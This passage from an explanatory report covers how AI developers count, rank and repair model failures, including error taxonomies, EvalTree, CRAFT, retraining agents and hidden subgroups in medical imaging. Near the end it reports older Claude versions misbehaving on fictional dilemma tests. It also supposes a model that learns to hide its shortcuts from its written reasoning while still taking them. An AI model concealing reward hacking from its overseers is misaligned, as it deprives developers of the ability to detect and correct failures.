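Across all the datasets, the errors are not very concentrated. The top two categories hold 27% of them, the top five hold 54%, and only the top ten together pass 80%. This is close to the approximation from Arbuzov and colleagues. On the three reasoning benchmarks, the top two categories hold 57% and the top five hold 82%. Narrowing the range of tasks about doubled the share of the top two.

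The order of the largest categories is less certain. The percentages put missing elements first, but the paper's main list, which runs from most to least prevalent, starts with logical reasoning errors, possibly because the percentages give small and large datasets equal weight. A developer deciding what to fix first would start with a different category depending on which ranking they used.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also tested how reliable the sorting was. A second language model accepted 91% of the first-stage explanations. But when they reworded the instructions and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand, a quarter of the pairs named different errors. The common categories were fairly stable. With a larger sample of 15% of failures, 88% of the original categories reappeared, and most of the differences were among the rare ones. With a 5% sample and a smaller model, eight of the ten most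 common categories reappeared, but only about half of the full list did. The published list also leaves out some rare categories altogether, which makes it much less useful for finding a rare and dangerous failure than for finding common weaknesses.

Like OpenAI's formatting category, these categories mix errors of different severity. One answer with a "missing required element" gave only one of the three solutions to an equation. Another named the active ingredient of a Parkinson's drug but left out the inactive ones, which could matter to a patient with an allergy.

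These are also errors on tests, so their frequencies depend on which questions the test designers chose. Many of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. The results are better evidence of how widely errors spread across tasks than of what current models get wrong most often.

### Failures of agents

Researchers have published many taxonomies of agent failures, but their percentages are hard to compare because they can depend heavily on how finely each study divides the failures. *ProbeAgent* (2026) tested 22 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model as an agent, and sorted 961 of their failures in two ways. Among eight fixed categories, the largest was incomplete work, with 264 failures (27%). Among groups based on descriptions generated from the failures themselves, the largest had 11 failures (about 1%). The 264 cases of incomplete work were spread over 163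 of these groups.

A developer with the first list would probably start by addressing incomplete work, then find no single thing to fix. The second list may divide failures too finely, because one change could repair failures with different descriptions. Some groups contained failures from several models or harnesses, which suggests that changing the model alone wouldn't remove them.

The percentages also depend on how many labels each run can receive. *UniACE* (2026) sorts failures into six categories and allows several labels for each failed run, so its percentages are shares of labels. Suppose that 100 failed runs all exceed their time limit, and that 60 of them also contain a reasoning error. Timeouts occur in 100% of the runs but make up 62.5% of the labels. Barke and colleagues allow only one label per run. If they labelled those 60 runs as reasoning errors, timeouts would make up 40%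 of the labels.

Some studies also sort failures by different principles. Barke and colleagues label what went wrong at the critical step, such as the agent ignoring its instructions or a safety policy blocking it. They contrast this with an earlier taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, which sorts failures in multi-agent systems by whether they arose in design, coordination or verification. The categories in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* differ from one system to the next, which makes systems even harder to compare. Only three broad headings stay the same: problems with the whole system, with an agent's role and with the subject matter.

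An even spread of failures across categories may reflect how researchers built a dataset. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), failures divide fairly evenly between reasoning, control of the task's steps, and actions. The researchers inserted these failures into existing runs to test whether a program could diagnose them. An even mix is useful for that test, but it isn't evidence that agents' failures are spread evenly across these categories in real use.

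Even with natural failures, the results depend on the tasks. Jarmak discusses a study in which agents completed only about half of 34 programming tasks, and warns against treating its percentages as typical of the best coding agents. Samples can also be small. The 142 failed traces in *Aegis* come from five workloads and three models, an average of fewer than ten for each combination, so one or two traces could change which category came first within a combination.

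Published categories can still help a team notice failures it would otherwise miss. An early taxonomy in Jarmak's project left out the kinds of failure that turned out to dominate the project's traces, although public taxonomies already had related categories.

### A label shared by failures and successes

Even a correct count of failures can point to the wrong cause. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents repair websites, games, mobile apps and server software. Some agents could only read, edit and run code, while hybrid agents could also look at the running application and click on it.

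Reviewers studied 214 attempts in detail and noted five kinds of problem, and one attempt could have several. The most common problem among the 84 failures by hybrid agents was a gap in verification, where the agent left some behaviour unchecked or tested an outdated version. This occurred in 82 failures, or 98%. The repair was wrong or incomplete in 61, and 59 had gaps in observation, meaning that the agent never looked at something relevant.

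The reviewers found that nearly all the agents checked their work incompletely, including in 36 of the 41 successful attempts (88%). A team that looked only at failures would miss this and conclude that it should work on verification first. All 70 failures by agents that couldn't see the application involved gaps in observation and verification, partly because the experiment had given those agents no way to look.

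Better checking might still help. Wang and colleagues also recorded whether a hybrid agent tested the relevant behaviour in the running application after its last substantial edit. For server software, agents that did so succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 6% for those that didn't. The figures were 84% and 11% for mobile apps, 46% and 6% for websites, and 17% and 13% for games. These differences don't prove that the final check caused success, since easier tasks may leave an agent more time to check. But this specific behaviour distinguishes successes from failures, which the broad label barely does.

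The narrower behaviour was also easier to judge reliably. Two reviewers agreed on 28 of 32 attempts for the final check, and on the same number for the gap in verification. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77 for the final check but only 0.30 for the gap, because almost every attempt had a gap. For mistaken diagnoses, the reviewers agreed on just 2 of the 32 attempts, often disagreeing because one wrote "unknown" where the other wrote "not observed".

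Microsoft's programmers avoided this mistake when they received many reports of crashes that seemed to be caused by a reliable part of Windows. The same outside company's driver was running on 96% of the computers that crashed. That would mean little if almost every computer had the driver, so they checked how often it appeared in all error reports, and the share was well below 96%. They contacted the company, which found the bug in its code. AI developers can make a similar comparison by labelling a sample of successful runs as well as failed ones.

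### Where to expect concentration

There are fewer ways to fail at a narrow task, which probably explains much of the difference between ErrorAtlas as a whole and its three reasoning benchmarks. The apartment assistant that Husain worked on also had concentrated problems, and it handled the same few kinds of request. A general chatbot or coding agent gets much more varied requests, so its failures are likely to be more spread out unless many of them have the same cause.

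A single cause can quickly dominate failure counts when it triggers the same failure repeatedly. In February 2007, malware called Renos made the Windows desktop crash and restart in a loop, and reports rose from zero to almost 1.2 million a day. Three days after Microsoft released a fix, they had fallen below 100,000. An AI product could have a similar surge if a faulty instruction or a broken tool affected every conversation, and ranking errors by frequency would easily find the cause.

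Renos also shows why a team should know what its count measures. Relatively few computers were infected, but one of them sent 27,000 reports. Counting affected users instead of reports would have made the problem look much smaller. An agent that retries a failing action hundreds of times could inflate a count in the same way if its developers count each attempt as a separate failure.

The errors in a large category may not share a single fix. Goruslu's coding mistakes were concentrated in the parts of the software that handle business rules and databases. This suggested where the company could add reviews and tests, but no single correction would remove all the mistakes. By contrast, every error in one of Microsoft's buckets should disappear when programmers fix the bug. To find out whether the errors in a large category are related in this way, an AI developer can try a fix on a few cases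 and see how many others it repairs.

### Severe and unreported failures

None of these counts measures how much harm the failures did. The closest figure is Boehm and Basili's estimate, quoted by Walkinshaw and Minku, that at most 10% of defects cause about 90% of downtime. Even if that is right, those defects may not be the most frequent. In Goruslu's data, only 13 of the 374 defects concerned authorisation, which controls who may see or do what. In a healthcare system, one such defect could expose patients' records.

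Counts also leave out failures that nobody reports. Glerum and colleagues estimate, from measurements on more than 100,000 computers, that Windows XP users submitted 40% to 50% of their error reports and Vista users submitted 70% to 80%. Vista could also report more kinds of error. A rise in reports after such a change may mean only that Microsoft was learning of a larger share of failures.

Missing reports distort a ranking most when some failures are easier to notice than others. Windows can detect a crash, but a spreadsheet that shows the wrong total will usually keep running. Suppose the office assistant's users report half of its formatting errors and half of its misread requests, but only 5% of its wrong figures, because most of these look plausible. The developers would get 3,000 reports of formatting errors, 495 of misread requests and 150 of wrong figures. Wrong figures would drop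 from second place to third, although they cause more harm than the other two. To find the unreported ones, the developers would have to check a random sample of answers that nobody had complained about.

Searching by type can find some rare failures that a ranking would leave near the bottom. A team at Microsoft searched the reports for particular kinds of memory error that attackers can exploit, however common they were. Over five years, it discovered attacks on security flaws that Microsoft hadn't known about. The team could do this because it knew what an attack might look like and the attacks had caused errors that Windows could report.

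## Retraining experiments: what fixing the weakest categories achieves

The formula for the value of a fix includes *r*, the fraction of a category's failures that the fix removes. A developer can't predict *r* by counting failures. To find out how much a fix achieves, researchers have identified a language model's weakest skills, trained it further on examples of them (targeted retraining) and tested it again. Most of these experiments used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the results may not carry over to the largest models.

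### Building a tree of skills

An average score can hide large differences between skills. On MATH, a set of difficult maths problems, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% right when it had to count combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% when it had to analyse shapes using trigonometry. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EVALTREE*, describe a method for finding such weaknesses without anyone listing the categories in advance. EvalTree builds a tree of skills in four steps:

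1. A language model reads each question and its solution, and writes a phrase describing the skill the question needs.
2. A second model converts each phrase into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to phrases with similar meanings.
3. A clustering program uses these numbers to split the questions into two to ten groups, choosing whichever number of groups separates them most cleanly. It then splits each group in the same way, and stops when no split separates the questions well.
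4. A language model names each group by summarising the names of the smaller groups inside it.

Each group is a node of the tree. The top node contains every question, and each lower node contains the questions for a narrower skill. The developer then calculates the model's accuracy at every node.

Low accuracy on a few questions may be bad luck, so EvalTree runs a binomial test at each node. The developer sets an accuracy threshold, and the test gives the probability that a model with exactly that accuracy would get that few questions right or fewer. If the probability is below 5%, EvalTree treats the node as weak. With a threshold of 40%, a node with 100 questions counts as weak if the model gets 31 or fewer right, but a node with 20 questions counts as weak only if the model gets 3 or fewer right.

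A weak node may still be too broad to be useful. A model might do badly on algebra overall because it can't do abstract algebra, while handling simple arithmetic well. EvalTree therefore reports a node only if every node directly below it with at least 20 questions is also weak. Otherwise it looks further down the tree. It tests so many nodes that some will look weak by chance. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for this, and leave developers to allow for it when they set the threshold.

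The EvalTree paper tested whether its method finds real weaknesses by making up results for an imaginary model with ten known ones. The model had a 70% chance of answering an ordinary question correctly, but only a 14% chance if the question needed one of the weak skills. EvalTree's list of ten weaknesses covered on average 81% of the questions for each known weakness, and 71% of the questions it covered needed a weak skill. A simpler method used a language model to identify what 50 failures had in common, given 50 successes as well. Its list covered 95% of the affected questions, but only 48% of the questions it covered needed a weak skill. A developer using that list would have spent about half the effort on skills the model already had.

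### Training on the weak skills

Zeng and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. They used 4,000 MATH problems to look for weaknesses and kept 1,000 others for testing. With a threshold of 40%, EvalTree found nine weaknesses. GPT-4o mini then wrote 128 new problems with solutions, each aimed at one of the nine, and the researchers trained Llama on them. They repeated the training five times.

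Average accuracy rose from 48.7% to 52.4%, a gain about 2.5 times as large as the gain from 128 general mathematics problems. A programming model also improved on DS-1000, a set of data-science tasks, where its accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.9%.

These are good results for 128 examples, but errors fell by only about 7% on MATH and 11% on DS-1000. The overall scores also don't give *r* for any single category, because a large improvement in one weak skill and none in the other eight could produce the same average.

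The size of the gain also depends on how the program groups the questions. Zeng and colleagues tried a different clustering method, which always splits a group in two. The model scored a similar 52.9% on MATH but only 33.4% on DS-1000, where the gain was little more than half as large.

Sometimes a low score reflects a fault in the test, and retraining to raise it would make the model worse. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models at a node about communication in sensitive situations. An automated filter classed 19.5% of the requests at this node as toxic, compared with 4.7% across the whole dataset. When one answer was toxic and the other wasn't, voters at this node preferred the toxic answer 87% of the time. GPT-4 was losing votes by refusing toxic requests, so retraining it to win those votes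 would have taught it to comply.

### Sorting grading criteria instead of questions

A question often requires several skills, and a wrong answer doesn't show which of them the model lacks. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts grading criteria instead of questions. A criterion for a finance question might be that the answer identifies the right line of a cash-flow statement before calculating a ratio. The data covers 1,161 finance and law questions with 20,443 criteria, about 18 per question.

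The model answers every question, and a second language model judges whether each answer meets each criterion. CRAFT arranges the criteria in a six-level tree and calculates the pass rate at every node. It then selects the nodes with the lowest pass rates, starting with a strict cut-off and relaxing the cut-off until it has enough. Once it selects a node, it rules out the nodes above and below it, so that no criterion counts twice.

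Gupta and colleagues generated 40 training questions for each selected node and had a stronger "teacher" model answer them. They trained each of four small models on about 1,000 of these examples. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same amount of data aimed at weaknesses that EvalTree found, and on untargeted data based on randomly chosen finance or law questions. They tested all the models on 13 other benchmarks, seven in law and six in finance. The benchmarks used formats such as multiple choice, while the original questions required long written answers, so a model couldn't do well by only copying the style of its training data.

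| Model | Subject | Untargeted data | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Law | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Law | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Law | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Law | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Finance | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Finance | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Finance | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Finance | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |

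CRAFT had the best finance average for all four models and the best law average for three of them. EvalTree beat untargeted data in five of the eight comparisons, so targeting weak categories doesn't always work better than adding more data from the same field.

CRAFT's eight leads over untargeted data range from 0.3 to 8.4 points, and the smaller ones are hard to trust. Gupta and colleagues measured how much scores varied when they reran the same trained model, but not how much scores would vary if they repeated the training. In a second comparison in the same paper, CRAFT's law average for Qwen3-4B is 50.4 instead of 53.0, and that 2.6-point difference is larger than four of the eight leads.

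The second comparison tested whether CRAFT benefits from being able to pick nodes from any level of the tree. When the researchers limited it to a single level, Llama's law average fell from 50.3 to 43.6 at one level and 40.1 at another. Both are below the 46.9 Llama reached with untargeted data. If this holds up, a team that divides its errors too finely or too coarsely could do worse by targeting the weakest categories than by not targeting any.

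### Losses behind a better average

Qwen3-8B's finance average was one point higher with CRAFT than with untargeted data, but the six benchmarks behind that average moved in different directions.

| Benchmark | Untargeted data | CRAFT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench (questions about company filings) | 21.8 | 12.7 | −9.1 |
| TAT-QA (calculations from tables and text) | 48.8 | 36.5 | −12.3 |
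| ConvFinQA (arithmetic over several questions) | 32.3 | 35.1 | +2.8 |
| FiQA-SA (positive or negative sentiment) | 71.8 | 82.1 | +10.3 |
| FOMC (stance on monetary policy) | 52.1 | 59.9 | +7.8 |
| MLESG (environmental and social topics) | 38.0 | 44.0 | +6.0 |

The model trained with CRAFT was better than the untargeted model at classifying text, but worse at finding and calculating figures in company documents. An analyst who wanted those figures would be better served by the untargeted model, despite its lower average. The two models are equally good overall if a point on FinanceBench or TAT-QA counts for about 26% more than a point on the other four benchmarks, and the untargeted model is better if it counts for more than that.

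The paper compares trained models only with each other, so these differences don't prove that CRAFT made Qwen3-8B worse than it was before training. The untargeted data may have improved the two scores while CRAFT's data left them unchanged. A developer deciding whether to release the retrained model would need to test the original model too.

The 12-point gap on TAT-QA is far larger than the variation between runs, which was only about one point, although Gupta and colleagues point out that results on open-ended numerical benchmarks are noisier. With the other three models, CRAFT beat untargeted data on TAT-QA by 5 to 15 points, so a developer couldn't have predicted the loss from those models' results.

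Most of the other losses were small. CRAFT scored below untargeted data in 14 of the 52 comparisons across four models and 13 benchmarks, and in nine of those 14 the gap was less than two points. A team that looked only at averages would miss the two large losses as well as the small ones.

### Changing the instructions instead

A team that can't retrain its model can still change the model's instructions. Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026) automate this in *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*. A model attempts each of 90 to 160 practice problems five times. GPT-4.1 then reads the failed attempts, looks for the earliest mistake in each, and sorts the mistakes into categories. The method discards any category that occurred in only one problem and keeps the ten with the most failed attempts. GPT-4.1 writes advice for each of these, with an example of a wrong and a right approach, and the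 method adds the advice to the instructions.

The researchers tested the new instructions on different problems from six datasets. GPT-4.1-mini's average accuracy rose from 66.1% to 69.1%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rose from 74.2% to 77.5%. GPT-4.1-mini improved most on FOLIO, where the model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements. Its accuracy there rose from 75.1% to 81.3%. It gained only 0.6 points on MMLU-Pro's general-knowledge questions, probably because advice on how to reason can't supply missing facts.

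Singh and colleagues also varied how many categories the advice covered, which directly tests whether fixing a few common categories is enough. On the FOLIO practice problems, accuracy was 72.5% without advice, 78.4% with advice on the top three categories, and 79.7% with advice on the top five. Adding five more categories didn't help. On problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, advice on the top three made no difference, and accuracy rose only with advice on all ten, from 52.4% to 53.7%. These scores come from the same problems that GPT-4.1 used to write the advice, so they may overstate the gains. The difference between the datasets still fits the field counts, in which how concentrated the errors were depended heavily on the range of tasks.

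Sorting the errors into categories accounted for only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 ten unsorted failures and asked for advice, accuracy on the FOLIO practice problems rose to 77.1%, achieving about two-thirds of the full method's gain. On AIME, accuracy reached 53.4%, almost as high as with sorting. A small team might reasonably start by reading ten failures and changing its instructions, and develop error categories later.

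### What support thresholds leave out

All three methods ignore categories with too few examples. Singh and colleagues require at least two problems, CRAFT requires more than 30 criteria, and EvalTree ignores nodes with fewer than five questions. With an accuracy threshold of 40%, EvalTree in practice needs at least six questions to report a node as weak, even if the model fails every one. This is because a model with 40% accuracy would get five out of five questions wrong 7.8% of the time, which is too often to pass the 5% test.

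These support thresholds matter because a node with few criteria can look weak by chance. Suppose a tree has 200 nodes and the model's true pass rate is 80% at all of them. With five criteria per node, about 12 nodes would have a measured pass rate of 40% or less, and a developer who trained on the weakest nodes would be fixing weaknesses that didn't exist. With 31 criteria per node, almost certainly no node would score that low.

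But the same rule excludes rare failures, however serious. Suppose the office assistant's developers write 10,000 grading criteria, of which ten check that it doesn't delete customer data. Even if the assistant fails all ten, CRAFT won't treat them as a separate category. The ten failures count towards a larger node but have little effect on its pass rate. If that node has 300 criteria and the assistant passes 90% of the other 290, the ten failures lower the pass rate from 90% to 87%.

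Singh and colleagues use so few problems that their requirement of two has a similar effect, though it sounds much less strict. If one problem in 1,000 triggers a certain failure, a set of 100 problems has only about a 0.5% chance of containing at least two of them. Attempting each problem five times doesn't help, because five failures on one problem still count as one problem.

A team that already knows about the deletions can get past a support threshold by writing more tests for them. But the methods of Zeng and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both look for low pass rates. If the assistant deletes the wrong record in one of every 1,000 requests to edit data, its pass rate on those requests is 99.9%, so neither method would select this category, even with a million tests.

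The category with the lowest pass rate also may not have the most failures. A node with 40 criteria and a pass rate of 30% has 28 failures, while a node with 1,000 criteria and a pass rate of 80% has 200. CRAFT would choose the first, although Ng's ceiling is about seven times higher for the second. Choosing the first can still make sense, since a model that usually fails at something may have more to learn from extra examples. But "weakest" here means the highest failure rate, not the most failures or the most harm. Training for the worst subgroup also ranks categories by how badly the model does on them, not by how much harm each failure causes.

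A simple change would be to set each category's threshold according to its severity. A developer might accept a 90% pass rate for formatting but require 99.99% for requests that could delete data. EvalTree already lets the developer choose a threshold, but it applies the same one to the whole tree. Separate thresholds would put deletions back on the list, if the developers had thought of them and had enough tests to measure such a high pass rate.

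### Testing a repair on the failures that prompted it

The experiments described above started from benchmarks. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) starts from the logs of a model in use, although the requests in this experiment came from a public dataset. Its agent sorts the failures, decides which ones training could fix, writes the training data, retrains the model and tests the result.

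They tried it on a small model that sorts requests into 30 types, such as translating a phrase or checking a flight. The model got 2,546 of 2,999 requests right and 453 wrong. In many of the errors, it confused two similar types. For example, it failed on 40 questions about flight status and labelled 39 of them as questions about the time, probably because both kinds of question can begin with "how long". The agent put together 1,254 training examples from corrected failures and similar requests that belonged to a different type. After retraining, the model got 450 of the 453 failed requests right. The process took an hour and cost about $3.50.

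The paper describes this as an improvement from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the two percentages cover different sets of requests. The original model answered 84.9% of all 2,999 requests correctly, while the new model correctly answered 99.3% of the 453 that the original got wrong.

A more serious problem is that the training data included corrected versions of failures from the test set. The 99.3% result therefore reflects memorisation as well as general learning, and probably overestimates how often the model would get similar new requests right. To estimate that, the agent could have set aside some failures in each category for testing and trained only on the others.

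Song, Razdan and colleagues avoid this problem in *Learning from Generalization Patterns* (2025). Their system groups a model's errors on one set of questions and writes a plan for fixing each group. It then applies the plans to a separate set of training questions, so the model never trains on the questions that revealed its weaknesses. The researchers measure the result on a third set. A one-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 original examples and 500 generated ones improved on all four benchmarks.

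Song and colleagues report an average improvement of 32% over ordinary training, but most of it comes from one benchmark. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 51.2%. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the model had barely learned the task beforehand. On the other three benchmarks, the model gained only 2 to 3.2 points, a relative improvement of about 5%. AugGPT, an older method of generating extra data, reached 45.2% on HellaSwag with the same number of generated examples, so most of the gain there seems to come from adding extra data of any kind.

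In a separate test, the researchers removed the step that groups the errors and plans a fix for each group. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points on HellaSwag and 0.3 points on a set of science questions. These drops are a better estimate of what the categories contributed than the headline figure, and they are much smaller.

### Checking what a repair breaks

Retraining changes the whole model, so it can cause errors on requests the model used to handle correctly. Atreja and colleagues therefore retest a sample of earlier successes, and their agent rejects a new version that fails on more than two of them. In the experiment with 30 request types, the new model failed on one of the 198 it was retested on. If the same proportion held for all 2,546 earlier successes, it would fail on about 13 of them, but one failure in 198 is compatible with anything from one to about 70. Even 70 new errors would be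 far fewer than the 450 errors it fixed.

The agent then tried to fix two of the three remaining failures by adding 17 training examples. Accuracy on the original failures fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so the attempt broke about four cases that the first round had fixed, and the agent went back to the earlier version. Similarly, when the agent trained a spam filter, adding examples of spam helped the filter catch more spam but also made it flag more ordinary messages. The agent had to add examples of ordinary messages to correct this.

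A limit of two regressions counts all regressions equally. If the office assistant's new version started deleting data in two test cases, it would pass the same check as a version with two new formatting errors. The check can also miss rare regressions. If a new version breaks one in every 1,000 requests that the old version handled correctly, it will pass a check on 198 such requests more than 99% of the time. A team could lower the risk by writing a separate set of tests for its most severe known failures and rejecting any version that fails one.

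Fixing one type of error can make the opposite type more likely. The agent also had to improve a model that marks the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. The original model marked 11,367 things it shouldn't have and missed 1,890 names. The agent retrained a larger model and had it mark a name only when its score was at least 0.99, instead of the usual 0.5. The number of passages with errors fell from 2,740 to 821. A higher cut-off suits this task because false names were six times as common as missed ones. But if the model were removing patients' names from medical records, a missed name would be much worse than a false one, and a cut-off of 0.99 could do more harm than good.

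Logs can also contain bad corrections. Atreja and colleagues simulated a team that retrains a maths model on everything in its logs. Some questions were corrupted, and some of the "corrections" were the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell from 71.6% to 62.6% after the first round of retraining, although only 15% of the new data was corrupted in a harmful way. Their agent, which filtered out such examples, raised its model's accuracy from 75.9% to 81.2% over three rounds.

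Filtering seems to have mattered more than targeting. In a second test, the researchers corrected every answer, so the methods differed only in which examples they used. The agent's model reached 72.2% on 572 questions, while a model trained only on clean, untargeted data reached 71.2%. On a test of this size, a one-point gap could easily be due to chance. The agent's model also scored slightly lower on the noisy questions (61.7% against 62.6%), although the agent had chosen some of its examples to help with them.

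### Repairs that don't spread or that hide the fault

Even a repair that works on new questions of the same kind may not carry over to other situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) studied this with older versions of Anthropic's Claude, which sometimes misbehaved in a test built from fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour, so the test score alone would have made the problem seem smaller than it was.

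Training that targeted the test less directly carried over better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training that carries over may matter most for rare and severe failures, because developers can't write training examples for situations that nobody has thought of.

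A repair can also make a failure harder to see. Suppose a developer penalises a model during training for taking shortcuts, and the penalty accidentally also applies to the model's written reasoning. The model could then learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them.

This kind of repair would mislead a team that finds failures by reading traces. If the team counted only the shortcuts the model discussed, the category would appear to have shrunk and would be given lower priority. To find the rest, the team would have to check what the model did, for example by comparing its changes to a program with the task's requirements.

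## Experiments on dangerous subgroups hidden by a good average

A category can score well even though the model fails on one kind of input within it. Suppose the office assistant correctly handles 99% of requests to edit customer records, but always edits the wrong account when a customer has two, which is the case in one request in 200. These requests account for half of the category's failures, but a team that compares categories by score will work on a different category because this one scores 99%.

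Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, called this problem hidden stratification. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different, and a good score for the whole label can hide a poor score for one kind of tumour. This matters in medicine because serious diseases are usually rarer than mild ones, so the cases the model handles poorly may be the most dangerous.

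### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A specialist can list subgroups in advance, but this finds only the subgroups somebody thought to list. In a test of a model that detects hip fractures, a radiologist sorted 643 fractures by position and appearance. The model detected 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of subtle ones. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the cases but more than half of those the model missed.

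A specialist can also look for patterns in the model's mistakes, much as developers do with traces. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a model trained to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays. Many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A radiologist then labelled each collapsed lung in the test set by whether the patient had a drain.

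The researchers measured performance by AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. The AUC was 0.87 for all collapsed lungs, 0.94 for those treated with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. The model therefore ranked about 6% of pairs wrongly when the collapsed lung had been treated and about 23% when it had not.

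In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had already been treated with a drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray, so the model had probably learned to recognise the drain as well as the condition. A collapsed lung can kill, but it is usually no longer dangerous once treated. The average hid poor performance on the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

Poor performance on a subgroup isn't always dangerous. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, a model's AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this gap was unlikely to matter to patients, because the disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

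### How a program finds subgroups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the drains automatically. They clustered the images, much as EvalTree clusters skills, using the numbers the model computes for each image just before its answer. Among the X-rays of collapsed lungs, 84% of those in a cluster with few errors showed a drain, compared with 17% in a cluster with many errors. A radiologist comparing the two clusters might well have spotted the difference. On the bone and joint X-rays, however, the clusters barely separated the known subgroups.

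Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a more elaborate program, which works in three steps:

1. **Embed.** A separate model converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It converts text in the same way, so a photo of a dog in snow gets numbers close to those for the phrase "a dog in snow".
2. **Slice.** Domino groups images that have similar embeddings, the same correct label and the same prediction. False alarms on similar images therefore tend to end up together.
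3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in each group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then searches thousands of phrases for the one that best matches what is left.

For the second step, Domino assumes that each image belongs to one of a fixed number of groups, and looks for the groups that make the data most likely. For an image with embedding *z*, correct label *y* and prediction *ŷ*, the likelihood is

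Σⱼ P(*j*) × P(*z* | *j*) × P(*y* | *j*)^γ × P(*ŷ* | *j*)^γ,

where *j* runs over the groups. A larger γ gives more weight to labels and predictions, which makes the errors in each group more alike, though the images may have less in common.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems with a known weak subgroup. In some problems, the subgroup was rare in the training data. In others, many of its labels were wrong, or the correct answer was correlated with an irrelevant feature. Domino found the subgroup in 36% of the problems, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%.

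A recent study suggests that such programs can find gaps that ordinary patient records don't reveal. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied a simplified version of Domino to a model that detects enlarged hearts. They tested the model on about a tenth of their 223,228 chest X-rays. When they divided the test images by age, sex, other conditions and similar records, the model's sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60%. Across the 15 subgroups the program found, sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98%.

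The 10% came from a subgroup with unusually many men and a high average body mass index. The model's accuracy there was 89%, slightly above its overall accuracy of 87%, because most of these patients had normal hearts and the model was right about them. Anyone who checked only accuracy would have thought the subgroup was fine.

Part of the wide range comes from the method, which groups images partly by the model's prediction. In one subgroup, the model had marked almost every image as showing an enlarged heart, so its sensitivity was 98% but it correctly cleared only 2% of the patients without one. Some gaps remain unexplained. For example, two subgroups had similar records, with many tubes and other support devices, but the model's sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other.

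Another difficulty, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), is that clustering images by their embeddings may miss failures caused by irrelevant differences, such as how a machine took the image, because training encourages models to ignore those differences. Bissoto and colleagues did find separate subgroups for front and side views, so the problem may mainly affect subtler differences.

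### Whether people can use the results

Someone usually has to work out what the images in a subgroup have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well 15 computer science students could do this. Each student looked at 12 groups of 20 photos and described where a model seemed to fail to detect an object. One description was "broccoli on pizza". The groups came from Domino, from a similar program called PlaneSpot, or from a random selection of the model's mistakes.

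The researchers then looked for other photos that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photos was at least 20 points lower than its overall accuracy for that object. 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random mistakes. Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant. These figures leave out 44 of the 180 descriptions because the researchers couldn't find enough matching photos. Some of the omitted descriptions may have been of the rarest subgroups.

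A description that fitted most of the photos was no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photos, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two programs. This can happen because the programs select photos that the model got wrong, so a group might consist entirely of giraffes behind fences even if the model detects most giraffes behind fences.

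Three students looked at each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. A team would be wise to test a description on new examples before paying for a fix.

### Training for the worst subgroup

Once a team knows about a weak subgroup, it can train the model to do better on it. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, so a small subgroup has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

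min over θ of max over *g* of *L*_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and *L*_g(θ) is the average training error on group *g*. In the version by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, each group has a weight. The algorithm raises the weights of groups with high errors, so that their examples change the model more.

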